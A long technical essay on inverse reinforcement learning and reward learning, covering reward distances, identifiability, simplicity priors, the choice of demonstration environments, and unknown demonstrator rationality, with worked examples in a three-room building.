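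Standardised Reward Comparisons (STARC), a family of distances by Skalse and colleagues, take the real transition probabilities into account. They reduce each reward to a standard form $c(R)$, divide by its size and compare the results:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert.$$

The distance ranges from 0 to 1 and gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, although the versions that track regret most closely take more computation. The bounds hold only for the environment and discount factor used to calculate the distance.

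Skalse's thesis uses a STARC distance to show how badly a learned reward can transfer. It considers a class that contains all rewards and any change in the transition probabilities. Whatever the true reward is, unlimited data from the old environment still leave candidates whose distance from it in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1, because the data reveal only the average reward of each action. For example, if an action leads to two rooms with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 for arriving there have the same average as rewards of 1,001 and −999. If the probabilities change to 51% and 49%, the first average stays at 1 but the second rises to 21. This construction needs very large rewards that depend on where the action leads, so it fails in a class without such rewards, though the shut door would still be a problem.

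### Teachers, computing time and wrong planners

The demonstrators so far have simply gone about their business. A helpful teacher would choose examples for what they reveal. The teaching dimension of a class is the number of examples that the best teacher needs for the hardest reward in it:

$$\mathrm{TD}(\mathcal{R}) = \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \min\{|D| : R \text{ is the only member of } \mathcal{R} \text{ that fits } D\}.$$

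Suppose the teacher can show the learner a room and its reward. In the building with ten thousand rooms, the class of rewards that give a point in exactly one room has a teaching dimension of 1, because the teacher only has to show that room. A learner who saw rooms at random would need about ten thousand draws, on average, to see it. Adding the reward that is zero everywhere, which is simpler than all the others, raises the teaching dimension to 10,000, because to teach that reward the teacher has to show every room. Any room she leaves out might be the one that gives a point. The parity rewards on 20 switches, with one reward for each choice of which switches count, have a teaching dimension of 20, since the teacher can turn on one switch at a time.

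The teaching dimension measures the number of examples, not computing time. A learner could in principle check every program of up to 100 bits, but there are more than $10^{30}$ of them. Learning in polynomial time means that the running time is bounded by a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the size of the problem. This requirement only makes sense for a family of classes of increasing size, such as parity on 10, 20, 30 and more switches. Having enough data does not guarantee fast learning. If some of the rewards the learner sees in the parity example are randomly wrong, a modest number of examples still determines which switches count, but nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find them.

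The observer may also have the wrong planner. Suppose that she assumes $f$ while the behaviour comes from $g$. The thesis calls $f$ robust to this mistake if

$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \implies R_1 \equiv R_2 \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2 \in \mathcal{R},$$

and if, in addition, $f$ can explain every behaviour that $g$ produces and makes the class identifiable when it is the right planner.

This can fail, for example, when the door is open and the rewards are 1 in A, 0 in B and 1.5 in C. An optimal demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.5 stays in A, because crossing B would be worthwhile only if the reward in C were above 2. An observer who knows the rewards in A and B but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the reward in C is at most 1.11. A machine that plans with 0.9 and this estimate also stays in A, and loses 3.15 in discounted reward by doing so. For the class of all rewards,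 the thesis proves that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no guarantee of a STARC distance below 0.5 is possible under the standard planners in any environment where actions make a difference.

### Choosing well without learning the reward

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* which classes of rewards let a machine choose well, whether or not it learns the reward. In their setting, a language model produces $k$ responses to a prompt and the machine must pick a good one. The true reward is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, and it belongs to a known class. For each prompt, the language model has probability at least $q$ of producing a good response. The training data consist of $m$ prompts, each with $k$ responses correctly marked as good or bad.

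A class is *alignment learnable* if one learner meets the following condition for every $q$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. There is a finite $k$, and for that $k$ and every larger one a finite $m$, such that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data, the learner picks a good response to a new prompt with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This must hold for every reward in the class, every distribution of prompts and every language model that satisfies the condition on $q$. The number of responses is rarely an obstacle. For example, if one response in ten is good, 47 responses include a good one at least 99% of the time.

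Whether a finite $m$ exists depends on what Hanneke and colleagues call the alignment dimension. Take $d$ pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The class shatters these pairs if, for each of the $2^d$ ways to pick one response from every pair, some reward in the class marks all the picked responses as good and all the others as bad. The alignment dimension is the largest $d$ for which the class shatters some set of $d$ pairs, and a class is alignment learnable exactly when this dimension is finite.

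Simplicity limits the alignment dimension. There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of at most $n$ bits, and shattering $d$ pairs requires $2^d$ different rewards. So if every reward in a class has a program of at most $n$ bits, the class has an alignment dimension of at most $n$, however odd the rewards are, and it is alignment learnable given unlimited computing time.

Rewards don't need short descriptions to be learnable. In one of the paper's examples, infinitely many prompts each have two possible responses. The first response is always good, and an arbitrary list of coin flips, one per prompt, determines whether the second is good too. Nearly all these rewards have no finite description, yet the alignment dimension is 0 because no reward in the class gives the second response a higher value than the first. The machine needs no training data because it can pick the first response whenever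 the language model produces it, and the second otherwise.

The usual method of learning a reward and then optimising it can fail even on this class. A learner that fits the training data perfectly may choose a reward that marks the second response as good for every new prompt. The two responses then tie, and unlucky tie-breaking can select a bad response every time.

Another example shows a limitation of any learned reward that takes only the values 0 and 1. Each prompt has $2p+1$ responses in a fixed order, which are good up to some cut-off and bad after it. The cut-off varies at random from prompt to prompt, and the training data contain no information about the cut-off for a new prompt. The language model produces only the last good response and the first bad one, equally often, so a machine that sees both can always choose correctly by taking the earlier one. If it instead chooses the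 response with the higher learned reward and breaks ties with a fair coin, it will choose the bad one with a probability of at least $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{4p}$, whichever 0-1 reward was learned.

This objection has less force against ordinary practice, because reward models usually output real numbers, and a score that falls steadily along the order would solve the example. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning a real-valued reward first can work in general.

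Taking the earlier response is a form of pessimism. The machine keeps the reward functions that fit the training data and rate at least one candidate as good, then accepts a response only if all of them rate it as good. This rule fails in a variant of the coin-flip example where the two responses swap roles at one unknown prompt. Either response might be the bad one for a new prompt, so the rule rejects both.

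For every class of finite alignment dimension, a learner can use a tournament to choose good responses without learning the reward function. It trains a comparator to predict which of two responses is good when exactly one of them is. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of candidates and picks the response with the most wins. Suppose there are $b$ bad candidates and at least one good one, and the comparator is right about every pair that contains one of each. Each good response then beats all $b$ bad ones, while a bad response can beat at most the other $b-1$, so the winner is good.

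The thesis is part of Skalse's wider research programme, which covers how to express goals, how to measure the difference between two goals, and what happens when a machine pursues a goal that is slightly wrong. The programme also covers which learning methods converge to a good enough goal, how much data they need, how sensitive they are to false assumptions about people, and how to optimise a goal safely when it is only roughly right. Alignment learnability answers the convergence question for one-step choices with correct labels and new prompts like the old ones. It needs no measure of the difference between goals, because the learner outputs a choice. It does not address false assumptions about people. The thesis does, though with unlimited data and mostly for the class of all rewards. A designer with a simple goal typically faces a small class of rewards, limited data and a new environment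 all at once, and neither work covers that combination.

| Notion | What it is a property of | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | A class, a planner and an environment | With unlimited data, no regret in that environment, if equivalent rewards have the same best policies |
| PAC estimate of the feasible set | A class, a planner, a range of environments and a data source | Unlimited data determine the set |
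| Low regret in the training environment | A class, an environment and a data source | Rewards that produce the same data share a best policy there |
| Low regret in new environments | A class, a set of environments and a data source | Low regret in the training environment, if the set includes it |
| Finite teaching dimension | A class and a data source | A suitable finite set of examples identifies each reward |
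| Polynomial-time learning | A family of growing classes, with a data source and a standard of success | A polynomial amount of data is enough |
| Robustness to a wrong planner | A class, an environment and a pair of planners | Identifiability under both planners |
| Alignment learnability | A class alone | Good choices among a language model's responses |

### What a designer needs

Someone who writes a goal in one line usually wants a machine to pursue it in places where nobody has demonstrated it. She therefore needs low regret in new environments, and she needs it even if her model of the demonstrator is somewhat wrong. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of planners that might describe the demonstrator, one learner should satisfy

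$$\Pr\big(\text{regret in } M' \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{for all } R \in \mathcal{R},\ M' \in \mathcal{M},\ g \in \mathcal{G},$$

with an amount of data and computing time that she can afford. The results on transfer mean that she can't have this for all rewards and all environments. She has to commit herself to something narrower, such as "the door may open, and exactly one room pays a point". An appeal to simplicity then becomes a claim that the true reward lies in a small class $\mathcal{R}$, and she needs a reason to believe that claim which doesn't come from the demonstrations.

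The weaker notions are still useful to her. She can test identifiability before collecting any data. If she can find two rewards in her class that produce the same behaviour in the old environment but require conflicting plans in the new one, more demonstrations won't help, and she should open the door or ask people to compare clips of C. If the robot will never leave the factory where it was trained, low regret in that factory is enough, and copying the demonstrator may achieve it without learning a reward. An estimate of the feasible set doesn't determine what the machine should do, but it shows that the value of C is unknown, so a cautious machine could ask about C before going through the door. Most designers don't need to identify the exact reward, though an economist who wants to know how much drivers value a cheaper car may need to.

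## Choosing the simplest reward among those that fit the behaviour

Even when an observer knows the demonstrator's planner and, from unlimited data, her exact policy, many rewards usually still fit her behaviour. The observer can choose the simplest one without more data, and people often choose between rival explanations this way. Having the full list of candidates helps show which reward the observer would choose.

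### The rewards that fit

For a noisily rational demonstrator, one formula describes the whole feasible reward set. It is neatest for the maximum causal entropy planner, the variant of noisy rationality that uses soft values. Set $\beta = 1$ and write $v(s)$ for the soft value of state $s$. The planner is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\{Q(s,a) - v(s)\}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')], \qquad v(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a).$$

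Taking the logarithm of the first equation, substituting the second and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] + v(s).$$

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) characterises in this way all the rewards that lead to a given policy $\pi$. Any function $v$ gives such a reward. If we compute $r$ from $v$ with the formula, then $r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ equals $\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. In each state, the exponentials of these numbers over the actions add up to $\exp v(s)$, because the probabilities add up to 1. So $v$ is the soft value for this reward, and the reward leads to $\pi$.

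Only $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ contains data. It is about −0.34 for an action that the demonstrator takes 71% of the time, and −4.6 for one that she takes 1% of the time. The term $v(s)$ adds the value of her current state, and $-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ subtracts the discounted expected value of her next state. These two terms are potential shaping with potential $-v$, averaged over next states. Behaviour in one environment therefore determines the reward only up to shaping. In a building with ten thousand rooms and three actions in each, the reward table has 30,000 entries. The policy gives 20,000 independent numbers, which leaves 10,000 free, one for each room.

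If the demonstrator follows the version of noisy rationality based on $Q^*$, the formula is the same except that $\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)}$ replaces $\log \pi(a \mid s)$.

### Rival rewards in the three rooms

In the three-room building with the door shut and $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose that the demonstrator chooses B over A 71% of the time, whichever of the two rooms she is in. Suppose also that the reward depends only on the room. Applying the formula to the action that ends in B, first from A and then from B, gives

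$$R(A) = \log 0.71 - 0.9\,v(B) + v(A), \qquad R(B) = \log 0.71 - 0.9\,v(B) + v(B),$$

so $R(B) - R(A) = v(B) - v(A)$. In room A, staying must earn the same as leaving, since both earn $R(A)$. The two actions differ by 0.9 in log-probability, which means that $0.9\{v(B) - v(A)\} = 0.9$. The rewards in A and B therefore differ by exactly 1. In C she could only stay, which has probability 1 and log-probability 0, so $R(C) = 0.1\,v(C)$ and can be any number at all.

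So the feasible set contains every triple of the form $(a,\ a+1,\ c)$. It excludes the simplest reward, zero everywhere, because someone who earned nothing in either room would choose between them at random.

The optimal planner is less helpful because the zero reward always fits under it. The rule "take the simplest reward that fits" therefore returns zero for every demonstrator, under any sensible measure of simplicity. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) show that this problem cannot be fully solved. An indifferent agent may behave exactly like one with a goal, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would sometimes mistake an agent with a real preference for an indifferent one. They therefore require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

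With the zero reward ruled out, the sparsest rewards in the noisily rational demonstrator's feasible set have one non-zero entry. These are "B is worth 1" and "A is worth −1". Someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A, and Shehab and colleagues use this same pair to introduce the ambiguity of IRL. The table compares these two rewards with three others that produce the same behaviour while the door is shut.

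| Reward | A | B | C | Non-zero entries | Best plan from B once the door opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is worth 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Stay in B |
| A costs 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Stay in B or move to C, equally good |
| The difference split evenly | −½ | ½ | 0 | 2 | Stay in B |
| B is worth 1 and C costs 5 | 0 | 1 | −5 | 2 | Stay in B |
| B is worth 1 and C is worth 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | Move to C |

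One of the two sparsest rewards gives −1 in A and 0 elsewhere, and the other gives 1 in B and 0 elsewhere. Adding 1 to every room turns the first into 0 in A and 1 in both B and C, so both rewards put B exactly 1 above A. Both also give C a 0, but this makes C equal to B under the first reward and equal to A under the second. If the second is the true reward and a machine plans with the first, it may move to C for good and lose 9.

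Many algorithms replace the count of non-zero entries with the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which makes even more rewards tie. The sum $|a| + |a+1|$ equals 1 for every $a$ from −1 to 0, so the two sparse rewards tie with the even split and everything else in between. All of these rewards set C to zero.

Now suppose the truth is "B is worth 1 and C costs 5". The behaviour contains no information about C, so giving C a non-zero value makes the reward more complex without improving the fit. A sparsity prior therefore always sets C's value to zero. In effect, it treats a lack of evidence about C as evidence that the demonstrator does not care about C. A machine that plans with "A costs 1" then has no reason to avoid C, and loses 54 if it moves there from B and stays. A machine that plans with "B is worth 1" is safe when the door between B and C opens, because it prefers B. But if a builder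 closes off B and connects A to C, this machine becomes indifferent between A and C, and would lose 45 by settling in C.

Setting C to zero might still be a sensible guess, because in a building with ten thousand rooms, most people are probably indifferent to most of them. But the designer has to hold this belief about people before she sees any behaviour.

### Ng and Russell's penalty

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* dealt with the surplus of candidates by preferring rewards under which the observed policy is clearly better than the alternatives. As Amin and Singh write it, the rule is to choose the feasible reward that maximises

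$$\sum_{s} \Big\{ \min_{a \neq \pi(s)} \big(P_\pi(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;-\; \lambda |R(s)| \Big\}.$$

Here $P_a(s)$ lists the probabilities of the next state after action $a$, $P_\pi(s)$ does the same for the action that the demonstrator takes, and $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ lists the value of each state if she keeps to her policy. The first part of the expression is therefore the margin by which her action beats the next best one. The second part penalises large rewards, with a strength $\lambda$ that the designer sets. The size of each reward also needs a cap, because doubling all the rewards would otherwise double the whole expression. In a lecture, Martin justifies both the penalty and the cap on the grounds that small rewards are "more natural".

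The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the penalty pushes the reward to be non-zero in only a few states, and that a larger $\lambda$ gives a simpler reward. The penalty subtracts $\lambda$ from the objective for each unit of reward in any state, so a state keeps a non-zero reward only if each unit there adds more than $\lambda$ to the margins.

Take an optimal demonstrator in the three rooms, who always chooses B, and cap the rewards at 1 in either direction. The margin is $R(B) - R(A)$ in A and again in B, and C has no margin because nothing she does there makes a difference. The rule maximises

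$$2\{R(B) - R(A)\} - \lambda\{|R(A)| + |R(B)| + |R(C)|\}.$$

The solution is −1 in A, 1 in B and 0 in C for any $\lambda$ below 2, and zero everywhere for any $\lambda$ above 2. So the penalty produces neither of the two sparsest rewards that describe a preference for B, because the margin term is larger when A and B both have nonzero rewards. It does set the reward in C to zero, for the same reason as before.

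The sudden collapse to zero also happens in larger problems. Amin and Singh saw it in their experiments once $\lambda$ reached about 1. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a large $\lambda$ just below the value at which the collapse occurs.

The same experiments tested the rule on sparse rewards. On a 10×10 grid, one random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the other 94 had none. The walls of the grid formed a maze, and the learner saw the optimal policy for that maze. Amin and Singh tried the rule on 100 random mazes with ten values of $\lambda$ and kept the maze and $\lambda$ that gave the estimate closest to the true reward. The estimate for the worst square was still off by more than 5 on average, which is more than half the largest reward. The test was generous to the rule because the true reward was simple in the way the penalty favours, and because Amin and Singh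 used the true reward to choose the maze and the penalty.

### Rewards that seldom change

Shehab and colleagues apply the idea of choosing the simplest fit to tasks that last a fixed number of steps, $T$, with a reward that may change along the way. The formula for the feasible set then holds at each step:

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v_{t+1}(s')] + v_t(s), \qquad v_T = 0.$$

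These equations are linear in the unknown rewards and values, so a computer can easily check whether a given kind of reward fits the behaviour. Among the rewards that fit, the paper looks for one that changes as few times as possible.

The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task. It uses binary search to find the longest final stretch of steps that one fixed reward can explain, testing each candidate stretch by checking whether the linear equations have a solution. It then records a switch in the reward at the start of that stretch and repeats the process on the earlier steps.

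This algorithm always finds a solution with the fewest switches, which greedy methods often fail to do. If another solution had its last switch earlier than the algorithm's, its final stretch would contain a stretch that the algorithm had already found impossible to explain with one reward. The same argument applies to each earlier switch, so no solution has fewer switches. The argument also requires that the reward chosen for a later stretch never affects whether one reward can explain an earlier stretch. This holds because adding the same shaping to the reward at every step of the earlier stretch can offset any change in the values at its end. (The printed proof changes the reward only at the last step, which would itself be a switch, but making the same change at every step fixes the proof.) The number of linear systems to solve grows with the number of switches times $\log T$, and each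 takes polynomial time.

Sparse search is hard in general, and exact algorithms for it are rare. This exact algorithm is possible because the switches are ordered in time, so the search can handle them one by one. Rooms with non-zero reward scattered over a building have no such order.

In the experiment, an agent moved around a 5×5 grid for 50 steps, under a reward that changed at five random times. Apart from changing so rarely, the rewards were far from simple, since each was a table of random numbers. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes for each of ten random rewards. The agreement score compares the stretches it found between changes with the true ones, and is 1 for a perfect match and 0 on average for random guesses. When the algorithm had to estimate the policy from trajectories, the results were as follows:

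| Trajectories | Switches found (true number 5) | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

With less data, the algorithm accepts any reward that fits within a margin of error, and a wide margin lets it explain the behaviour with fewer switches. Shehab and colleagues present it as an advantage that the method gives a simpler account when there is more uncertainty, but here the simpler account was wrong. A designer who saw one switch after 200,000 trajectories could not tell from the result that there were five.

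The paper's other search looks for a reward with as few features as possible. It minimises the nuclear norm instead of the rank, so it isn't guaranteed to find the fewest. It still recovered both features in the home-and-water grid, with less noise than an earlier method for rewards that change. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the earlier method could handle far fewer demonstrations.

A more demanding test was whether the learned reward predicted behaviour in two new grids, one with added walls and one with sticky squares, where every action left the agent in place with probability 0.8. Shehab and colleagues scored each method by the log-likelihood of trajectories from an agent with the true reward, so higher (less negative) scores are better.

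| Policy used to predict behaviour | Added walls | Sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Best policy for the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copy of the old policy | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy IRL with one fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward closed about 94% of the gap between copying the old policy and using the true reward in the grid with walls, and 73% in the sticky grid. In three of four cases, the other two methods did worse than copying. So a reward that fits the old behaviour can do worse on transfer than using no reward, and a good assumption about the reward's structure can help a lot. However, the differences in score are small, and the paper gives no error bars for them.

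### When the simplest fit is the true reward

The proof about switches concerns the search. It guarantees that no reward in the feasible set changes fewer times than the one the algorithm returns. For that reward to be the true one, $R^*$, a further condition has to hold:

$$J(R^*) < J(R) \quad \text{for every feasible } R \text{ that is not equivalent to } R^*,$$

where $J$ is the measure of simplicity. The true reward must be strictly simpler than all its rivals, and no search of the feasible set can check this, since the observer doesn't know which member is true.

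Sometimes there are good reasons to believe the condition. Suppose the demonstrator in the three rooms has a fixed number of steps left and rewards may now depend on the action. If she earns a point for each step in B, she prefers B at every step except the last, when she chooses at random because she will earn nothing in the room she enters. An observer who allows any changes over time could also explain this with the reward "heading for B or staying there earns 0.9, except on the last step". That reward has one switch, while "one point for each step in B" has none. An observer who knows that people's goals don't change just before a task ends can reject the switching reward. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which an unchanging reward can be recovered from a task of fixed length.

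Simplicity separates the two rewards in this example because they differ over something the demonstrator does. It can't do the same for C. If C's value rises from 0 to 5 halfway through the task, but the door stays shut throughout, the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't change. The algorithm then correctly finds that a reward with no switches fits, although the true reward has one.

An assumption from outside the data can also break a tie. If the designer knows that no room has a negative reward, this rules out "A is worth −1" and leaves "B is worth 1" as the only sparsest fit. But the same assumption also rules out "B is worth 1 and C is worth −5".

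The gridworld results also rest on the assumption that the true reward is simple. Shehab and colleagues generated true rewards with few switches, or with two features, and then searched for rewards with few switches or few features. The experiments show that such rewards can be recovered when the assumption is true, but they provide no evidence about how often it is true of people.

### Watching the demonstrator in several environments

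The observer can open the door and watch again instead of guessing the reward in C. Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward. One is harmless, because adding the same number to every state's reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, doesn't change what an optimal agent does in any environment. The other is that the agent had no chance to reveal a preference in its environment, and a new environment can fix that.

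Their example is a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. The agent may want only $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square $y$ on the way. Moving the walls shows that $y$ is rewarding too. In another maze, where $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, the agent prefers $y$, so the observer learns something about the relative sizes of the two rewards.

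If the experimenter can choose the transition probabilities freely, a small number of environments is enough. She first finds the best state by putting the states in pairs and letting the agent either stay in its state or swap to the other one in the pair. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates. She finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, she then offers the agent a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The odds at that point give the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

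For $d$ states and an error of $\varepsilon$, this takes on the order of $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ environments. With ten thousand rooms and an error of 0.01, about 35 are enough: 14 to find the best room, 14 to find the worst and 7 for the gambles. The number is the same whether the reward is a single point in room 417 or a random value in every room, so with this much control over the environment the observer doesn't need the reward to be simple. The guarantee assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, that its full policy is visible in every environment, and that the reward depends only on the state and is not constant.

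An experimenter usually has less control than this. In the 10×10 grid, Amin and Singh could only add or remove walls. Their algorithm looked for the maze that would rule out the most candidate rewards, whatever the agent did in it. After 25 mazes, the largest error on any square had fallen from more than 5 to 0.27, compared with 0.97 when the mazes were chosen at random. All these runs used the same penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$, so the improvement came from the new environments.

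For a noisily rational demonstrator, Cao and colleagues proved that the reward can be recovered up to a constant from two discount factors, or from two sufficiently different environments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into a test that a computer can run. If two people share a reward, the formula for the feasible set must give the same $r$ for both:

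$$\log \pi_1(a \mid s) - \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')] + v_1(s) = \log \pi_2(a \mid s) - \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')] + v_2(s).$$

This is one linear equation for each state and action, with $2|S|$ unknown values, where $|S|$ is the number of states. A constant added to every reward can never be detected, so the equations can at best determine the reward up to a constant. They do so exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank $2|S| - 1$.

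The test is simpler if the two people act in the same environment and differ only in their discount factors. One subtracts the transition matrices of the different actions from each other, stacks the results and checks that the rank is $|S| - 1$, which is 2 for the three-room building. With the door shut, the rank is only 1 because the actions allow a comparison only between A and B, so a second person with a different discount factor doesn't help. With the door open, the rank is 2. Rolland and colleagues note that the same condition is enough for a single demonstrator if the reward depends only on the state. In that case, one person would be enough in the three-room building with the door open.

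Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes on its own, like the weather or a stock market, the reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant, however many people one watches. This is because nobody's actions can show how much they value that part. Often the learned reward still gives the best policy in a new environment. They tested a 100-square grid with a wind that blew in one of four directions at random and pushed the agent along. The reward was not identifiable, but after four demonstrators under different wind patterns, any reward that fitted all of them gave the best policy under any other wind pattern. In general, rewards learned in some environments are safe to use in a new one exactly when watching a demonstrator there would not narrow the reward down any further.

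One of their results does support the hope that simple rewards are easier to learn. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest, productivity changes on its own, and the matrix had rank 552, but identifying the reward required rank 799. The firm's reward, however, was a weighted sum of three quantities: sales, existing capital and new investment. Once Rolland and colleagues gave the algorithm these three features, so that only the weights were unknown, the reward became exactly identifiable. The short description helped because the observer already knew which features it used. A search for low rank assumes only that some short list of features exists, which is a much weaker assumption.

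### Choosing which environment to watch

Demonstrations are often hard to obtain, so it matters which environments the observer picks. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who chooses an environment from a fixed list before each demonstration. The algorithm first goes through the whole list to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

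They prove that, after the first phase, regret in the worst environment on the list falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The bound depends on the number of independent directions in which the reward can vary, not on the length of the list. An environment that is not on the list may have additional error that more data cannot remove, because some parts of the reward are not revealed in any listed environment. For example, if the door is shut in every listed environment, the demonstrations cannot reveal the value of C. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the demonstrator is noisily rational with a known $\beta$, and that the numbers of states and environments are finite. If $\beta$ is wrong, the bounds grow by an amount proportional to the demonstrator's resulting suboptimality.

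In a test with 100 random 49-square mazes, actively choosing mazes from the start took 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case regret that going through them in turn reached after 100. This version was the fastest, but it skips the initial round that the proof depends on. The full two-phase algorithm caught up with it after about 60 demonstrations.

The algorithm often chose mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. In such a maze she wanders at random, which shows that the squares she can reach are all worth the same to her. The observer therefore has evidence for what it would simply assume under a sparsity prior.

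In another test, Villin and colleagues trained each method on 100 demonstrations from a varied set of environments and measured its worst regret over 1,000 new ones. Choosing the environments actively gave a regret of 0.13, and taking them in turn gave 0.20. In a single environment, IRL had a regret of 0.24 and behavioural cloning had 0.20, so here too a reward learned from one environment transferred worse than a copy of the behaviour.

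### Averaging over the feasible set

An observer who can't watch anyone in a new environment can still avoid relying on a single candidate reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proposes choosing the policy with the lowest average regret over the feasible set of rewards. The value of a policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward. It is therefore enough to compute the average reward, or centroid, once and plan with it as usual.

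The feasible set is infinitely large, so one must restrict it before taking an average. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, a natural choice, can favour some policies over others. In the three rooms with an optimal demonstrator, half of these rewards favour A and half favour B. A demonstrator who stays in whichever room she starts in must value A and B equally, and such rewards have a total weight of zero. The paper proves that the same bias can occur when rewards depend on the action. It instead limits the size of the values and of the advantages, which gives equal weight to every policy that the demonstrator might have shown.

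With these limits, the average has a very short formula. For the maximum causal entropy planner, every function $v$ in the feasible set has a counterpart $-v$, so the shaping terms cancel and the centroid is

$$\bar r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

For the optimal planner, after rescaling, the centroid is 1 for the action the demonstrator takes and 0 for her other actions in each state she visits. In a state she never visits, the algorithm gives every action the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions. This formula applies to the three rooms with the door shut, but the one for the maximum causal entropy planner doesn't, because it requires that she visit every state. If she always has three actions (left, stay and right), each step in C earns ⅓, while staying in B earns 1. A machine that plans with this reward therefore stays in B when the door opens, which loses nothing if the true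 reward in C is −5 but loses 36 if it is 5.

If the assumed planner is right, the best policy under the centroid is also optimal under the true reward in the original environment. In a new environment, it has the lowest average regret under the chosen weights, but it may do badly under the true reward. The paper states that the weights are a mathematical tool and do not describe how likely people are to have each reward.

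Averaging also loses the short description that made the reward attractive. The table of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy in another form and is just as long. In one simulation, a demonstrator on a 10×10 grid moved right for a few steps and then stopped. The new environment reversed the controls, so the action for "right" moved the agent left. A machine that planned with the centroid mostly repeated the demonstrator's actions, even though they now took it in the opposite direction.

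## When the demonstrator's rationality is unknown

So far the observer has known the planner. When a demonstrator walks from A to B and stays there, the observer can conclude that B is worth at least as much to her as A only by assuming that she tends to do what serves her. If she reliably did the opposite, the same walk would mean that she preferred A. Real people fall between these extremes. They procrastinate, overrate their abilities and misjudge odds in systematic ways that cannot be modeled as random noise.

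The observer could try to infer the planner along with the reward, choosing the simplest combination that fits the observed behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails even with unlimited data.

### Any reward fits some planner

In their setup, the observer knows the environment and the demonstrator's complete policy $\pi$, which is the best evidence that behaviour can provide. The policy picks one action in each state, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. A planner-reward pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

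For every policy and every reward there is a compatible planner. The proof takes one line: let $p$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Compatibility therefore rules out no reward at all. In Bayesian terms, the probability of the behaviour given a reward is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p),$$

which has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$, the probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

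Watching the demonstrator in more environments resolved much of the ambiguity when the planner was known, but it may not help here. Even if the policy covered what she would do in every building, with every door open or shut, a planner that always outputs this larger policy would fit it just as well.

Armstrong gives an informal example in which the observer even knows the agent's full program. The agent presses one button until somebody presses an override button, then switches to a second button, and switches back if somebody presses the override again. The same program fits three interpretations. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the override coerces it; it may want to press the second, in which case the override frees it; or it may always be rational, in which case the override changes what it wants.

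A machine that acts without knowing the reward can lose a lot. Write $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)$ for the regret of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. A result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply here, states that for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

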